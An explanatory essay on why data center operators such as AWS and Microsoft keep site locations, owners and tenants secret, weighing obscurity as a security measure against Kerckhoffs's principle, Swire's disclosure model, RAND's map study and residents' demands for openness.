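# Secrecy of data center locations and the limits of obscurity as a defense

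## What data center operators keep secret, and from whom

A data center is a building that houses servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Websites, banks and AI companies all depend on data centers, but many of the firms that operate them say little about where they are. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, rents computing capacity to other organizations from data centers around the world. In its published answers to customers, AWS says that it keeps the locations of these data centers "strictly confidential to maintain the security and privacy of customer data". Other operators leave their buildings unmarked, buy land under unfamiliar names or ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Security specialists use the word obscurity for protection that works only while an attacker does not know some fact, such as an address, and they disagree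 about how useful it is. Separately, people who live near the sites complain that these practices hide the projects from them.

### From single buildings to gigawatt campuses

Data center servers stand in racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. An ordinary rack draws about 10 kilowatts, and an AI rack draws ten times as much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, reports in its explainer *What you need to know about AI data centers* that Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 of the company's processors and uses over 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes. Fans cannot remove that much heat from a rack, so liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it to large cooling units outdoors. The building usually has a substation beside it, which lowers the voltage of grid power for the site, and a row of diesel generators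 in case the grid fails. A guarded boundary surrounds the site. AWS's *Perimeter Layer*, which describes the company's outermost defenses, lists security guards, fencing, intrusion detection and staffed gates, so a hidden address is at most one of several protections.

The industry measures a data center's size by its power. IT power is what the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. One large AI building can now draw more than 100 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that each building at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, needs about 147 megawatts, including cooling. A campus is several such buildings on one site. The largest AI campus that Epoch AI knows of is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon owns it, and the AI company Anthropic uses it. It has reached 1,037 megawatts of IT power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *AI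 data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Small data centers are still in use. The 96 sites that Epoch AI covers range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000, and ordinary cloud computing also runs in far smaller rooms. Size affects how easily a site can be kept secret. By Epoch AI's figures, the Abilene campus occupies 875 acres and had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, while a few racks in a rented hall in a city need far less land and far fewer workers.

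### Where it is, whose it is, what runs inside

The phrase "secret data centers" conflates three kinds of information that an operator can hide or disclose separately. The first is the location. The second is who owns the building and who rents the computers in it. The third is what happens inside, including which AI model is being trained, which machines hold which customers' records, and how the security controls work.

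In 2025, residents of St. Charles, Missouri, spoke at public meetings about a proposed data center whose location they knew but whose future user had not been named. A lawyer for the user would say only that it was a Fortune 100 hyperscaler, a company that runs data centers on a very large scale, and that such projects often stay confidential until they are announced. The developer later withdrew the application and promised a revised one, KCUR (2025) reported.

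An ordinary AWS customer, by contrast, knows who owns the computers and what runs on them, since the software is the customer's own, but does not know the street address of the data center.

A data center's owner and user can also be different companies. Faisal (2026) reports in *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease for 150 MW* that on November 23, 2026, the Dallas developer Applied Digital announced an 18-year lease of 150 megawatts, worth about $5.4 billion, to a customer it described only as a "tier-one investment-grade hyperscaler". Investors therefore do not know who the tenant is. In other cases, both names are public. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as the owner of the Colossus 1 data center and Anthropic as its user.

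What happens inside a data center is the hardest of these facts for outsiders to establish. A researcher can count a site's cooling units, estimate its power and read its permits, and still not know who is using the chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may not know the users even of sites its staff have fully analyzed, because AI companies rent capacity from firms such as Oracle and Amazon under arrangements that are often secret.

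Amazon calls its data center locations strictly confidential, but it also announces campuses by name. It has told residents of Somervell County, Texas, that it plans a campus near Glen Rose, on land adjacent to the Comanche Peak nuclear power plant, and has described where the site's water and electricity will come from. These announcements are compatible with the confidentiality claim only if the claim covers something narrower than the existence of a large campus, perhaps the locations of older or rented buildings, or which building holds a given customer's data. AWS does not make this distinction in the wording it gives customers.

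### The means of secrecy

The simplest measure is to leave the company's name off the building. The building could pass for a warehouse from the road, though the equipment around it makes it look different from above.

Cloud companies also disclose only the region where their data centers are located. The name of an AWS Region indicates a general geographic area, and each Region contains multiple data centers that AWS does not list publicly. Microsoft, IBM and Google did the same when ITPro Today published *WikiLeaks Publishes What It Says Is a List of Amazon Data Centers*, an article on a 2018 leak of Amazon addresses.

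A company can acquire land through a subsidiary whose name the seller won't recognize. Laidley LLC and Pelican Leap LLC in Louisiana, and Wurldwide LLC in Texas, were all fronts for Meta, according to Hunterbrook's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback*. Companies also use code names to hide their identities in correspondence with officials. Applied Digital's campus in Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people, was called "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel" in the paperwork before it became Delta Forge 1, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Another Louisiana project was called "Project Gondor".

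In colocation, a company rents space for its servers in a data center that someone else owns, so an outsider who looks up the property finds the landlord. This accounts for much of what the public does not know about Amazon's data centers. SourceMaterial's *Amazon’s hidden data centres* (2025) reported that an online directory listed four Amazon data centers in Germany, while leaked company records showed 50. Those 50 used at least 1.3 million megawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, an average draw of about 3 megawatts each, and most would be hard to notice from the street. Bloomberg's *Amazon Data Center Tally Tops 900 Amid AI Frenzy, Documents Show* (2025), which drew on the same leak, reported that colocation supplied about a fifth of Amazon's computing power.

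Operators also use nondisclosure agreements, which forbid the signers, often local officials, to reveal details of a project. The sociologist Eric Bonds and a research partner found such agreements in at least 25 of the 31 Virginia data center projects they surveyed, according to Michigan Public. The Lens' *‘A muzzle on elected officials’* (2026) explains that in Louisiana the agreements can bar officials from disclosing even the company's name. Secrecy can continue after negotiations end. WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) describes a development agreement with a water authority in Douglas County, Georgia, which the Atlanta station obtained with the company's name and much else blacked out.

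Companies are now abandoning this practice, at least on paper. Microsoft gave up nondisclosure agreements with local governments in March 2026, Amazon followed in October and OpenAI in November, according to Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*. Google has also announced plans to end the agreements or phase them out, WSB-TV reports. The pledges cover the companies' own dealings with public officials but not always those of partners or contractors. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin is still covered by two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency (Saxena, 2026). In *Putting communities first*, Microsoft also reserves the right to shield detailed designs and security controls from public records requests where the law allows. If the companies keep their pledges, communities should learn earlier where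 a site is and which company it belongs to, while much of what is inside stays private.

### Whom operators want to keep in the dark

Much of this secrecy is aimed at competitors and landowners and has little to do with attackers. A landowner who learns that a hyperscaler wants a particular field can raise the price, and a rival can go after the same land or grid connection. At a conference that Saxena covered, Stacie McDonald, who works in communications for developers, said that a nondisclosure agreement stops neighboring towns that want the project from learning which properties the developer is considering. Negotiating under such an agreement, or through a shell company, can also bring better terms on land and subsidies and let a developer play one place off against another, according to Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026). This kind of secrecy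 is useful only for a short time, because a competitor gains much less from learning the address once the company owns the land and has its tax break.

Residents can threaten the project, though not the servers. If they learn the location early, they can attend hearings, press their representatives or go to court before the vote. In St. Charles, the developer withdrew its application after a summer of objections. It is hard to keep residents uninformed for long (McDonald called the typical project the "worst kept secret ever"), because construction crews live and talk locally.

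When operators speak of security, they have the other groups in mind. These groups would gain quite different things from an address.

A lone attacker has a grievance and modest means, perhaps a few associates, and probably no help from inside. Someone angry at a company can't attack its data center without knowing which building to go to. Obscurity should work best against this kind of attacker, since someone with little patience may give up or settle on a target that is easier to find. It is unclear how patient such attackers are, or how much effort the search takes. An internet search may be enough to find a famous campus but useless for finding a rented floor in Frankfurt.

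Criminals seeking money can use a data center's location to steal equipment or to work out whose employees to bribe or threaten. The processors that Meta is installing in New Albany, Ohio, cost about $60,000 each, according to Neon Vagabond's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, so even a single rack is worth stealing. But hiding the building doesn't prevent much of the crime against data centers, because an intruder who gets in over the internet with a stolen password doesn't need to know where the server is.

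A hostile state could use a data center's location to plan a strike or sabotage, to study the power supply, or to place an agent among thousands of construction workers. It has satellites, intelligence officers and time, so it is also the adversary least likely to need the operator's help to find a large site. What runs inside may be a more valuable secret to a state than the location, because a state that knew which of several dozen campuses was training a company's most advanced model could concentrate its effort there.

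To protect against any of the three kinds of attacker, a data center's location would have to stay secret for as long as the building operates, long after the commercial reasons for secrecy have lapsed. Everyone who learns the address, including builders, utility staff, delivery drivers and former employees, would also have to keep it secret.

### Three positions

Operators such as AWS say that keeping locations secret helps protect customers' data, alongside guards, fences and other controls. Skeptics within the industry reply that anyone with a reason to look can find a data center, so the secrecy adds almost no protection. *Come on, you can't hide a data center*, an opinion piece in the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, calls it "entirely bogus". Campaigners, including the advocacy group Public Citizen, object to the secrecy and argue that nearby residents deserve openness and a say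 before a deal is made. Lawmakers in at least ten US states have introduced bills to restrict or ban nondisclosure agreements for data centers.

Part of this disagreement is about values: how much a community's right to know should weigh against a company's interests. The rest is about factual questions that evidence can settle, or at least narrow. These include how sites are discovered, how much work it takes to find one, and whether an operator can hide a site again after its address has appeared online. It is also disputed whether anyone could build a gigawatt campus unnoticed, and whether people who attacked data centers were able to do so because they learned the location or had known it all along.

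## The case for unmarked and unlisted sites

Amazon and Microsoft have told customers for years that they keep their data centers inconspicuous. AWS wrote in a 2016 white paper, *Overview of Security Processes*, that its data centers "are housed in nondescript facilities". It gave access to them, and information about them, only to employees and contractors with "a legitimate business need". Customers could not visit and got outside auditors' reports instead. Some customers present this secrecy as a selling point. BrickFTP, a file-transfer company that rents its servers from AWS, reassures its own customers in *Physical Security* that AWS won't tell even BrickFTP where those servers are.

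Microsoft's data centers look nondescript by design, according to Noelle Walsh, who oversaw their construction and operation when the company launched a virtual tour of a typical one. "We generally don't publicize where we are," she said. Posey (2016), a technology columnist, toured one in person with other journalists and thought its security was better than at some military sites. Microsoft was willing to have the reporters describe the inside of the building but forbade Posey to reveal its location.

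The companies say little about how an unmarked building makes data safer. Microsoft's current page on physical security mentions nondescript buildings alongside fencing and round-the-clock lighting, as one part of guarding the perimeter. The current AWS overview doesn't mention how the buildings look. A fuller argument has to draw on security standards and on what is known about how attackers plan.

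### What standards and governments recommend

The clearest support comes from ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of security measures for any organization that handles sensitive information. Control 7.3 of ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022) covers "securing offices, rooms and facilities". According to the summary in ISMS.online's *What Is Control 7.3?*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software, it contains four recommendations:

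- Put critical facilities where the public does not have access.
- Where applicable, make buildings unobtrusive, with minimum indication of their purpose and no obvious signs, inside or out, that they process information.
- Prevent outsiders from seeing or hearing confidential activities, and consider electromagnetic shielding.
- Don't make directories, internal telephone books or online maps that identify confidential facilities readily available to unauthorized people.

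The 2013 edition gave much the same advice under a different number. The second recommendation supports unmarked buildings, but "where applicable" allows exceptions for buildings that nobody could disguise. The fourth supports unlisted addresses, though an address that is not "readily available" may still be possible to find. The control also applies to every kind of organization, including a firm with one server room in an office block, which can hide the room's purpose by leaving the door unmarked.

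Industry advice similarly assumes that a data center will have comparable buildings nearby. In The Data Center Journal, a practitioner recommended avoiding any sign with the words "data center" and making the exterior blend in with neighboring premises, especially in a populated area. This is feasible in a business park full of large, plain buildings, but a campus in open farmland has no such neighbors.

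British guidance is more cautious. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the government body that advises on physical security, wants operators to deny hostile people the information they need to plan an attack. Its *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* recommends keeping sensitive information off public planning portals and sharing design details only with people who need them. It does not tell owners to leave their buildings unmarked, and against theft and terrorism it recommends something close to the opposite, a "strong security appearance or messaging" that persuades attackers to stay away.

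An operator can follow both sets of advice, up to a point. Microsoft's nondescript buildings stand behind tall steel and concrete fences, with bollards, patrols and cameras at the gates. A passer-by will notice the site but may not know what it is for or who owns it, which is all the ISO control calls for. But the fence also helps anyone already looking for a data center, because few warehouses have one like it.

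### The argument from search costs

Operators can leave a sign off a building and an address off a website at almost no cost, and an attacker then has to work to find the target. Impulsive and poorly equipped attackers give up, more capable ones lose time, and those who arrive still face the fence, the guards and the locks.

NIST's *FIPS PUB 31*, a June 1974 guideline for protecting federal computer facilities, offers a way to test whether secrecy is worth its cost. It told managers to multiply the loss from each threat by its yearly probability, and to adopt a measure only if it cost less per year than it took off the expected loss. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack on a data center would cost $50 million, that the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 per year, and that anonymity prevents one attack in twenty. The expected loss is then $50,000 a year, and anonymity saves $2,500 of it. That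 saving easily justifies leaving off a sign, but it would not justify a measure that delayed a building permit by a month.

Low cost is therefore a good argument for plain buildings and unlisted addresses, but not for every kind of secrecy. Code names, shell companies and agreements that silence officials can fuel a public backlash that puts the project itself at risk, as experts warned in coverage summarized by the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The numbers are also uncertain. The 1974 guideline states that there is no easy way to estimate the probability of a deliberate attack, and it must be harder still to estimate how many attackers a plain building deters.

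NPSA's account of how attackers prepare supports the claim that secrecy makes choosing a target harder and riskier. Attackers usually plan carefully and study a site first, because they may not get a second chance. A defender can stop them by making the information unobtainable or too risky to collect. If the address is on the company's website, an attacker can learn it at home without risk. If it isn't, the attacker may have to question employees or drive around likely buildings, and a guard trained to notice such behavior could report it. This works only if the attacker has to go out and look, because finding the address in public records is no riskier than reading it on the company's website.

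The benefit of secrecy also depends on how specific the attacker's target is. A person who wants to damage any Amazon data center can choose one of the campuses that Amazon has announced by name. Keeping the other sites secret gives them some protection, but it shifts the risk to the announced campuses and doesn't reduce it for Amazon as a whole. A person who wants the machines that hold one customer's records has a much harder search, since even the customer doesn't know which building those machines are in.

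Secrecy probably protects best against opportunists. The 1974 guideline advises planners to consider whether a burglar would expect to find valuables in a building and whether activists would see it as a symbol. A thief who takes a data center for a furniture warehouse has no reason to suspect that it holds processors worth tens of thousands of dollars each. For attackers with a cause, the owner's name matters more than the type of building, so an anonymous site has some protection from them as long as nobody connects it to the company they are angry with. According to the same guideline, a fence of three or four feet is enough to deter a casual trespasser, but no fence will stop a determined one. Obscurity likewise does little against organized criminals and hostile states, and nothing against employees, who know where they work.

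Even determined attackers lose some time searching for an unlisted site, but this delay is less useful to the operator than the delay from a wall. NPSA's scheme for resisting forcible attack is to deter attackers, detect them and then delay them, so that guards or police have time to respond. The 1974 guideline cites tests in which people with sledgehammers broke through a cinder block wall in about a minute and a half, and through eight inches of reinforced concrete in about ten minutes. Those extra minutes matter if an alarm is already sounding. A week that an attacker spends searching for an address doesn't help guards respond, because they don't know that anyone is searching. The attacker may lose interest in that week, or confide in someone who calls the police, but the operator can't count on either. Attackers also need to find the site only once, while a wall delays them on every visit.

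### Land, rivals and securities law

Companies also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to attackers, the oldest of which is the price of land. Quartz (2026) reports that in the 1960s Walt Disney Productions used dummy corporations to buy 27,443 acres in central Florida from 51 owners, at an average of $182 an acre. After Disney's name came out, nearby land prices rose more than 1,000%. Google has used similar methods in Arkansas, where Willowbend Capital and Forgelight Ventures, two Delaware companies with the same manager, fronted for its projects. In Mason County, Kentucky, three men offered a doctor $10 million for a 250-acre farm, 35 times what the doctor had paid in 1988, and would not name the buyer unless the doctor signed a nondisclosure agreement.

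Quartz also reports that farmland in central Ohio that once cost $30,000 an acre now sells for more than $150,000 when zoned for data centers. Part of that increase comes from the zoning and would occur whoever the buyer was, so it overstates how much more a company would pay if its name leaked. As a rough illustration, an extra $120,000 an acre would add $36 million to the price of Applied Digital's 300-acre site in Boyce, Louisiana. That is about 1% of the cost of the $3.6 billion campus, but far more than the cost of setting up a shell company.

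Besides keeping rivals away from a site, developers try to protect the names of possible tenants, the financing and the engineering plans, which may contain trade secrets, Stacie McDonald said at the conference Saxena covered. A tenant may insist on confidentiality. Elizabeth Howard, a city administrator, told the Star Tribune that a developer "simply was unable to discuss potential end-user details" without an agreement. This confidentiality is not unique to data centers. Hermantown, Minnesota, offers it to every developer that evaluates a site there, according to its economic development director.

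Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, told the US public radio network NPR, in an article that Michigan Public carried, that his company's main reason for having officials sign confidentiality agreements is securities law. Because Applied Digital is publicly traded, its plans for a new campus are "material non-public information", meaning facts that could move the share price and that other investors don't have. An official who learned of the plans and bought shares, or tipped off a relative, could break insider trading rules without realizing it, and the agreement warns officials of that risk. This is a sensible reason for confidentiality before an announcement, but it doesn't explain why Applied Digital still withheld the location when it announced that it had broken ground on a 430-megawatt site in the southern United States. Cummins said the small town nearby wasn't ready for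 "national media attention", according to Tom's Hardware.

Most of these motives last only until the deal becomes public. Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, told a local station, in remarks carried by ALT 92.3, that "once a deal is announced, every detail of it becomes public". The land purchase itself can also reveal the company. In Kline Township, Pennsylvania, once Amazon had bought the land and the deed was on record, "everybody knew it was Amazon anyway", as one person involved told Spotlight PA (2026). The exception is land that companies buy long before they need it. Quartz, citing the consultancy McKinsey, describes companies holding sites for five, seven or even ten years before building, and a company that is still buying neighboring fields has a reason to stay anonymous throughout.

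Commercial motives therefore explain most of the secrecy before construction, including the code names, shell companies and agreements with officials. Microsoft's recent policy change fits this reading. According to *Secret's Out* (McIntyre, 2026), the company is ending its active nondisclosure agreements worldwide, but Quartz reports that it will still use them when buying land from private owners, where a leak would raise the price. Microsoft still describes its buildings as nondescript.

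Security is the obvious reason for a company to withhold the address of a data center that has been running for ten years, or to refuse to give it to a paying customer, since land prices and insider trading rules explain neither. There may be other reasons, because secrecy also spares a company visits from thousands of customers and makes good advertising. Fortune (2015) described Amazon's hardened facilities as a selling point and reported that a talk on security at the company's annual conference was standing room only.

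ITPro Today singled out colocation companies as the exception to the industry's usual secrecy. They disclose their locations because their customers own the servers and need to know where to send equipment and technicians. Yet colocation companies run the same kind of building as other operators and face many of the same thieves and vandals, and Amazon rents space from them. If an undisclosed address were essential to security, their business could hardly exist. Operators seem to treat secrecy as a precaution worth taking when it doesn't interfere with sales.

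### The reply to "security through obscurity"

Defenders of unmarked buildings reject the criticism that they practice "security through obscurity". They say Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographers' rule against designs that depend on secrecy, doesn't apply to them because they don't rely on secrecy. Microsoft calls its approach defense in depth, or layered defense, and the nondescript exterior is the mildest layer. People who enter the server floor need prior approval and pass through full-body metal detection on the way in and out, and cameras watch the front and back of every rack. Software encrypts the data before it reaches the disks, so a stolen disk should be unreadable. At the launch of its virtual tour, Microsoft said it spent more than $1 billion a year on data center security.

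AWS makes similar provisions. In 2015 it had three physical barriers around its data centers, according to Fortune, and according to its 2016 white paper, staff had to pass two-factor authentication at least twice before they reached the servers. AWS also says that if a whole data center fails, automated processes move traffic away from it. An attacker who learns the address of one of these buildings has therefore overcome only one of several obstacles.

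This is a good answer to the charge of reliance, at least for companies that spend on this scale, though not for a small firm that hides its server room and fits a poor lock. It leaves open how much hiding the address adds to the other layers. Obscurity has a weakness that they lack, because anyone who obtains a company's list of addresses defeats the secrecy of every site on it at once, whereas cutting through a fence defeats the fence at only one site.

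Secrecy also makes the other layers harder to check. AWS customers can't inspect the fence themselves, so they have to trust the auditors. As a compromise, NPSA recommends that operators give customers the security details under a nondisclosure agreement during the tender process. Customers can then judge the protection before signing, without the details appearing online.

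## The case for assuming the location is known

Skeptics of secrecy want operators to design every data center as if attackers already knew its address. They take the idea from cryptography, where it has been a rule for well over a century. Whether the rule suits buildings is less clear, because cryptographers and military planners give nearly opposite advice about secrecy.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

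The rule comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire*, an article on ciphers that a French military journal published in January 1883. Kerckhoffs distinguished a cipher that a few people use for a short time from one that an army's commanders use indefinitely, and set six requirements for the army's cipher. Two of them matter here:

- The system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm.
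- The correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and to change it whenever they like.

The key is a short secret, such as a word that determines how the letters are scrambled. The system is everything else, including the tables, codebooks and machines. Kerckhoffs separated the two because, even if every clerk is honest, a codebook that many officers carry is at risk in every battle that any of them fights. He wanted the army to replace its code dictionary with a method that military schools could teach openly and neighboring countries could copy.

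Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, give the modern version, which is that a system's security must not rely on the secrecy of any part except the key. NIST's 2008 guide to server security has a similar rule, that security should not depend on keeping a system's implementation or components secret. The popular slogan "no security through obscurity" leaves out the key. Gantmann and Akhawe point out that people often forget that the key must be replaceable.

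A data center's address makes a poor security key. Thousands of people must know the address of a large campus, beginning with the construction crews, and it is nearly impossible to change. An operator that learns of a stolen password can replace it within minutes, but Applied Digital can't move its campus out of Boyce, Louisiana.

Kerckhoffs also considered how long a secret has to last. Some officers argued that a cipher needed to resist the enemy for only three or four hours, because battlefield orders soon go out of date. Kerckhoffs replied that many messages stay sensitive for longer, and that an enemy who has worked out a key can immediately read every later message that uses it. A developer preparing to buy land needs to keep the location secret only until the purchase, but secrecy against attackers is like the secrecy of a key, because a single leak can end it for good.

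Door codes, patrol times and which machines hold a particular customer's records are better secrets to rely on than a data center's location, because few people need to know them and the operator can change them. If an attacker found out which building held a customer's data, the operator could not move the building but could presumably move the data to another one.

An operator can follow this principle without publishing its address or putting a sign on the building, provided the site would be adequately protected if the address became public. If the operator would then have to raise the fence or hire more guards, it has been relying on secrecy.

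### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Military planners don't accept the cryptographers' slogan. They prefer the Second World War's "loose lips sink ships", and no commander publishes a map of a base's booby traps. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, tried to work out when each side is right. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire's 2004 article of that name sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. This gives four cases:

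| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain | Military |

In the open source case, outsiders who read a program's code find flaws and its authors fix them, while attackers learn little they couldn't have found anyway. In the military case, the enemy learns where the traps are and nobody on the defending side gains. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes that Swire ranks these effects only as high or low. His model can therefore sort cases but can't put a value on secrecy.

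Publishing a data center's address may have other benefits, especially for residents, but it does little to help the site's defenders. A software company that learns of a flaw can issue a repair, but a data center operator has no equivalent fix for a known address. The address therefore belongs in the bottom row of the table, and its column depends on whether attackers could have found the site on their own. The address of Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, is effectively in the public domain already, while that of a rented floor in Frankfurt that no directory lists is closer to the military case.

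Swire also explains why secrecy tends to protect computers less well than forts. In an early draft of the model, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but later ones walk around it if they have seen it before or someone has warned them. A hidden defense therefore works best against a first attack, and how long it keeps working depends on whether attacks are repeated, how much attackers learn from each one, and whether they tell one another. All three factors make secrecy less effective for computers. When Swire wrote the draft, the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its systems, and hackers could post a successful method online for others to copy.

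Data centers seem to be better placed on the first variable, because attacking a building is expensive and dangerous, and the attacker may not get a second try. But an attacker can look for the building without attacking it, and a failed search of public records takes only an evening. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire from a Princeton research center, summarizes the argument that secrecy doesn't help much when attackers can probe a system easily, and makes more sense when probing is difficult, impossible or pointless. So an address is worth protecting if only an insider could reveal it, but the company's silence gives it little protection if it is already in a county's online records.

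The second variable, learning, counts against hiding an address, because anyone who has found the building once can find it again. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which can film many intruders without any of them discovering where it is. The positions of cameras and alarms inside a data center might likewise stay secret through several break-ins. Swire's remedy for learning is to fill in the old pits and dig new ones between attacks, so that each attacker faces an unfamiliar defense. An operator can change patrols and passwords between attacks but cannot move a campus.

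Secrecy protects a site less when the people looking for it can share what they find. Suppose ten people want to find a site and each would need 20 hours. They would spend 200 hours in total if they worked separately, but only about 20 if the first to succeed posted the address online. Swire makes the same point about video games, where one player who finds the way past an obstacle can share it with everyone else through fan sites.

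However, network security experts told Swire that knowledge of a new attack often spreads surprisingly slowly, and that many attackers only follow step-by-step scripts. An address posted on an obscure website may never reach the next person with a grudge against the company. But for wartime, Swire advises assuming that a determined and competent enemy knows about any flaw the defenders know about. A government planning to protect data centers from another state should probably assume the same about their locations.

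Some computer specialists disliked the comparison between computers and buildings. Swire (2004), in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, answered one of them, Dave Aitel, on a security mailing list. Swire granted that people can copy information but not chairs, and asked whether that changed everything about security. He argued that some physical situations also involve many attacks, and attackers who learn from them and talk to one another. This argument fits data center addresses well, because an address is information that anyone can copy for free, even though the building itself is hard to copy.

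### What RAND found in public maps

Swire's model leaves open how much a published location helps an attacker. This became a practical question for the US government after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when federal agencies began removing maps and other geographic data from their websites. Two agencies that produce such data, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the US Geological Survey, asked RAND, a nonprofit research organization, whether attackers could use the data. RAND published its answer in 2004 as *Mapping the Risks*.

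The researchers first worked out what attackers need to know, using hypothetical attacks on a range of American sites. They then searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programs and offices, in 30 agencies and departments, that gave the public geographic information. From these they picked 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive details about important sites. Each dataset faced two tests:

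- Usefulness: would it help someone choose and locate a target, or plan an attack on it?
- Uniqueness: could the same person get the information elsewhere, for example from a company, a local government or a visit to the site?

To apply the uniqueness test, the researchers also looked at more than 300 sources outside the federal government. In one case study, a federal agency's website showed the location of an offshore platform near Santa Barbara, California, but so did a commercial nautical chart and a county map.

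Fewer than 6% of the 629 datasets, or at most 37, appeared useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1%, or at most six, appeared both useful and unique, and agencies had already withdrawn those from public view. The researchers found no dataset that was essential to an attacker. They had chosen the datasets that looked most sensitive, so the shares for all federal geographic data were probably even lower.

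RAND's distinction between finding a target and planning an attack matters more for data centers than the percentages do. Attackers have plenty of sources for a site's location, and RAND concluded that restricting public data was unlikely to hinder them much. Much less is public about a site's internal layout or current security practices. An operator with a limited budget for secrecy should therefore protect floor plans and guard schedules before the address. NPSA's advice to keep design details off public planning portals fits this finding.

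Restricting data can also harm the people who use it, and RAND proposed weighing that harm as a third test for officials deciding whether to withhold something. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004), a short summary of the study, gives the examples of fishing crews who need accurate charts and emergency services that need current maps. A fire department similarly needs to know where a data center stores its diesel, but the operator can tell the department privately. The department's need is therefore a weaker argument for publishing an address than the crews' need is for publishing a nautical chart.

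The study's results apply only partly to data centers. It covered sites such as dams, refineries and airports, which are easy to recognize and which their owners mostly don't try to disguise. It also examined federal data as it was more than 20 years ago. RAND did not examine whether someone could combine harmless pieces of data from different sources into something sensitive, and did not rule it out. This is a serious gap for data centers, because finding one may mean connecting a deed in the name of an unknown company with a permit for a row of generators, two documents that are of little use to an attacker separately.

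RAND also made an exception for weak points that are neither obvious nor widely known, such as a choke point in a power grid or a telecommunications network. A gigawatt campus is too conspicuous to qualify, but a plain city building where many networks connect might well qualify, as might a rented hall that a bank's payments depend on. The study therefore supports the skeptics on the largest sites and, to some extent, the defenders of secrecy on small but important ones.

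### Operators that publish their sites

Some companies don't keep their data center locations secret. Google publishes a directory of its data centers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Colocation companies also disclose where their data centers are.

An operator that publishes its sites has to rely on protections that still work once an attacker has found them, such as guards, fences, encryption and a second site that can take over the work. Amazon and Microsoft say they have most of these protections too, but a company with a public directory can't excuse a weak fence by saying that nobody knows where it is.

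Google's decision to list its data center locations is evidence that a very large operator can function when they are known, but it doesn't show that disclosure is harmless. Google may have judged that its campuses were too big to hide and that it lost nothing by listing them. A public list also needn't include every rented room or tell customers which site holds their data. In 2018 Google, like Amazon, still told its cloud customers only the region where their data was stored. The main difference between the two companies may therefore be how they describe their secrecy, rather than what they keep secret.

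### Discoverable but still costly to discover

Defenders of secrecy can accept most of this and still object that an attacker who could find a data center has not necessarily found it. *Disambiguation of Security and Obscurity*, an essay on computer security, illustrates this argument with SSH, a service administrators use to log in to a server remotely. SSH normally listens on port 22, a standard numbered channel, but an administrator can move it to another. Anyone who scans the whole server will still find it, but attackers who try port 22 on millions of machines will miss it. The essay concludes that making a target harder for attackers to find always improves its security.

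"Always" is too strong for a building, for the reasons Swire's model suggests. The extra work protects a site only until someone does it and publishes the result. Server administrators can then change the port again, but data center operators can do nothing equivalent. Still, the basic claim is right, and it is the same as the search-cost argument for leaving off the sign. Gaps in the public record also give it some support. According to the Federation of American Scientists, no complete public database of data center locations exists. Several independent directories compile locations from permits, news articles and other open sources, but they vary in completeness and accuracy. Someone looking for a particular building may search all of them and find nothing or the wrong address.

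CERIAS, a security research center at Purdue University, separates good uses of obscurity from bad ones. Keeping a system's details secret can add to an attacker's work, as it does for military systems and trade secrets. Obscurity is misused when owners discover a flaw and try to stay safe indefinitely by preventing anyone from disclosing it, which generally doesn't work for long. By this standard, an operator can reasonably keep a well-guarded building's address off its website, but if it is hiding the address because it knows the back fence is easy to climb, it needs to fix the fence.

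If the difficulty of searching protects a site, then gathering scattered facts into one list does some harm even if every fact was already public. *Protecting Sensitive Information* (Boyd, 2011) argues on similar grounds that scientists, journalists and the public should voluntarily restrain themselves in particularly sensitive areas, and that neither journalists nor governments should draw attention to sensitive information in ways that make it more dangerous. Boyd prefers this to legal limits on speech. But voluntary restraint works only if nearly everyone who has the information exercises it, and a data center's neighbors, competitors and former employees have no particular reason to.

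## The public's case against secret data center projects

People who live near a data center learn where it is by the time construction starts, so their main complaint about secrecy is that they find out too late. A large campus can use as much electricity as a city and a good part of a town's water. Its generators and cooling fans make noise, and it often receives years of tax relief. Residents want to know about all this while officials can still refuse the project or ask for better terms, whereas an attacker can wait until the project is announced.

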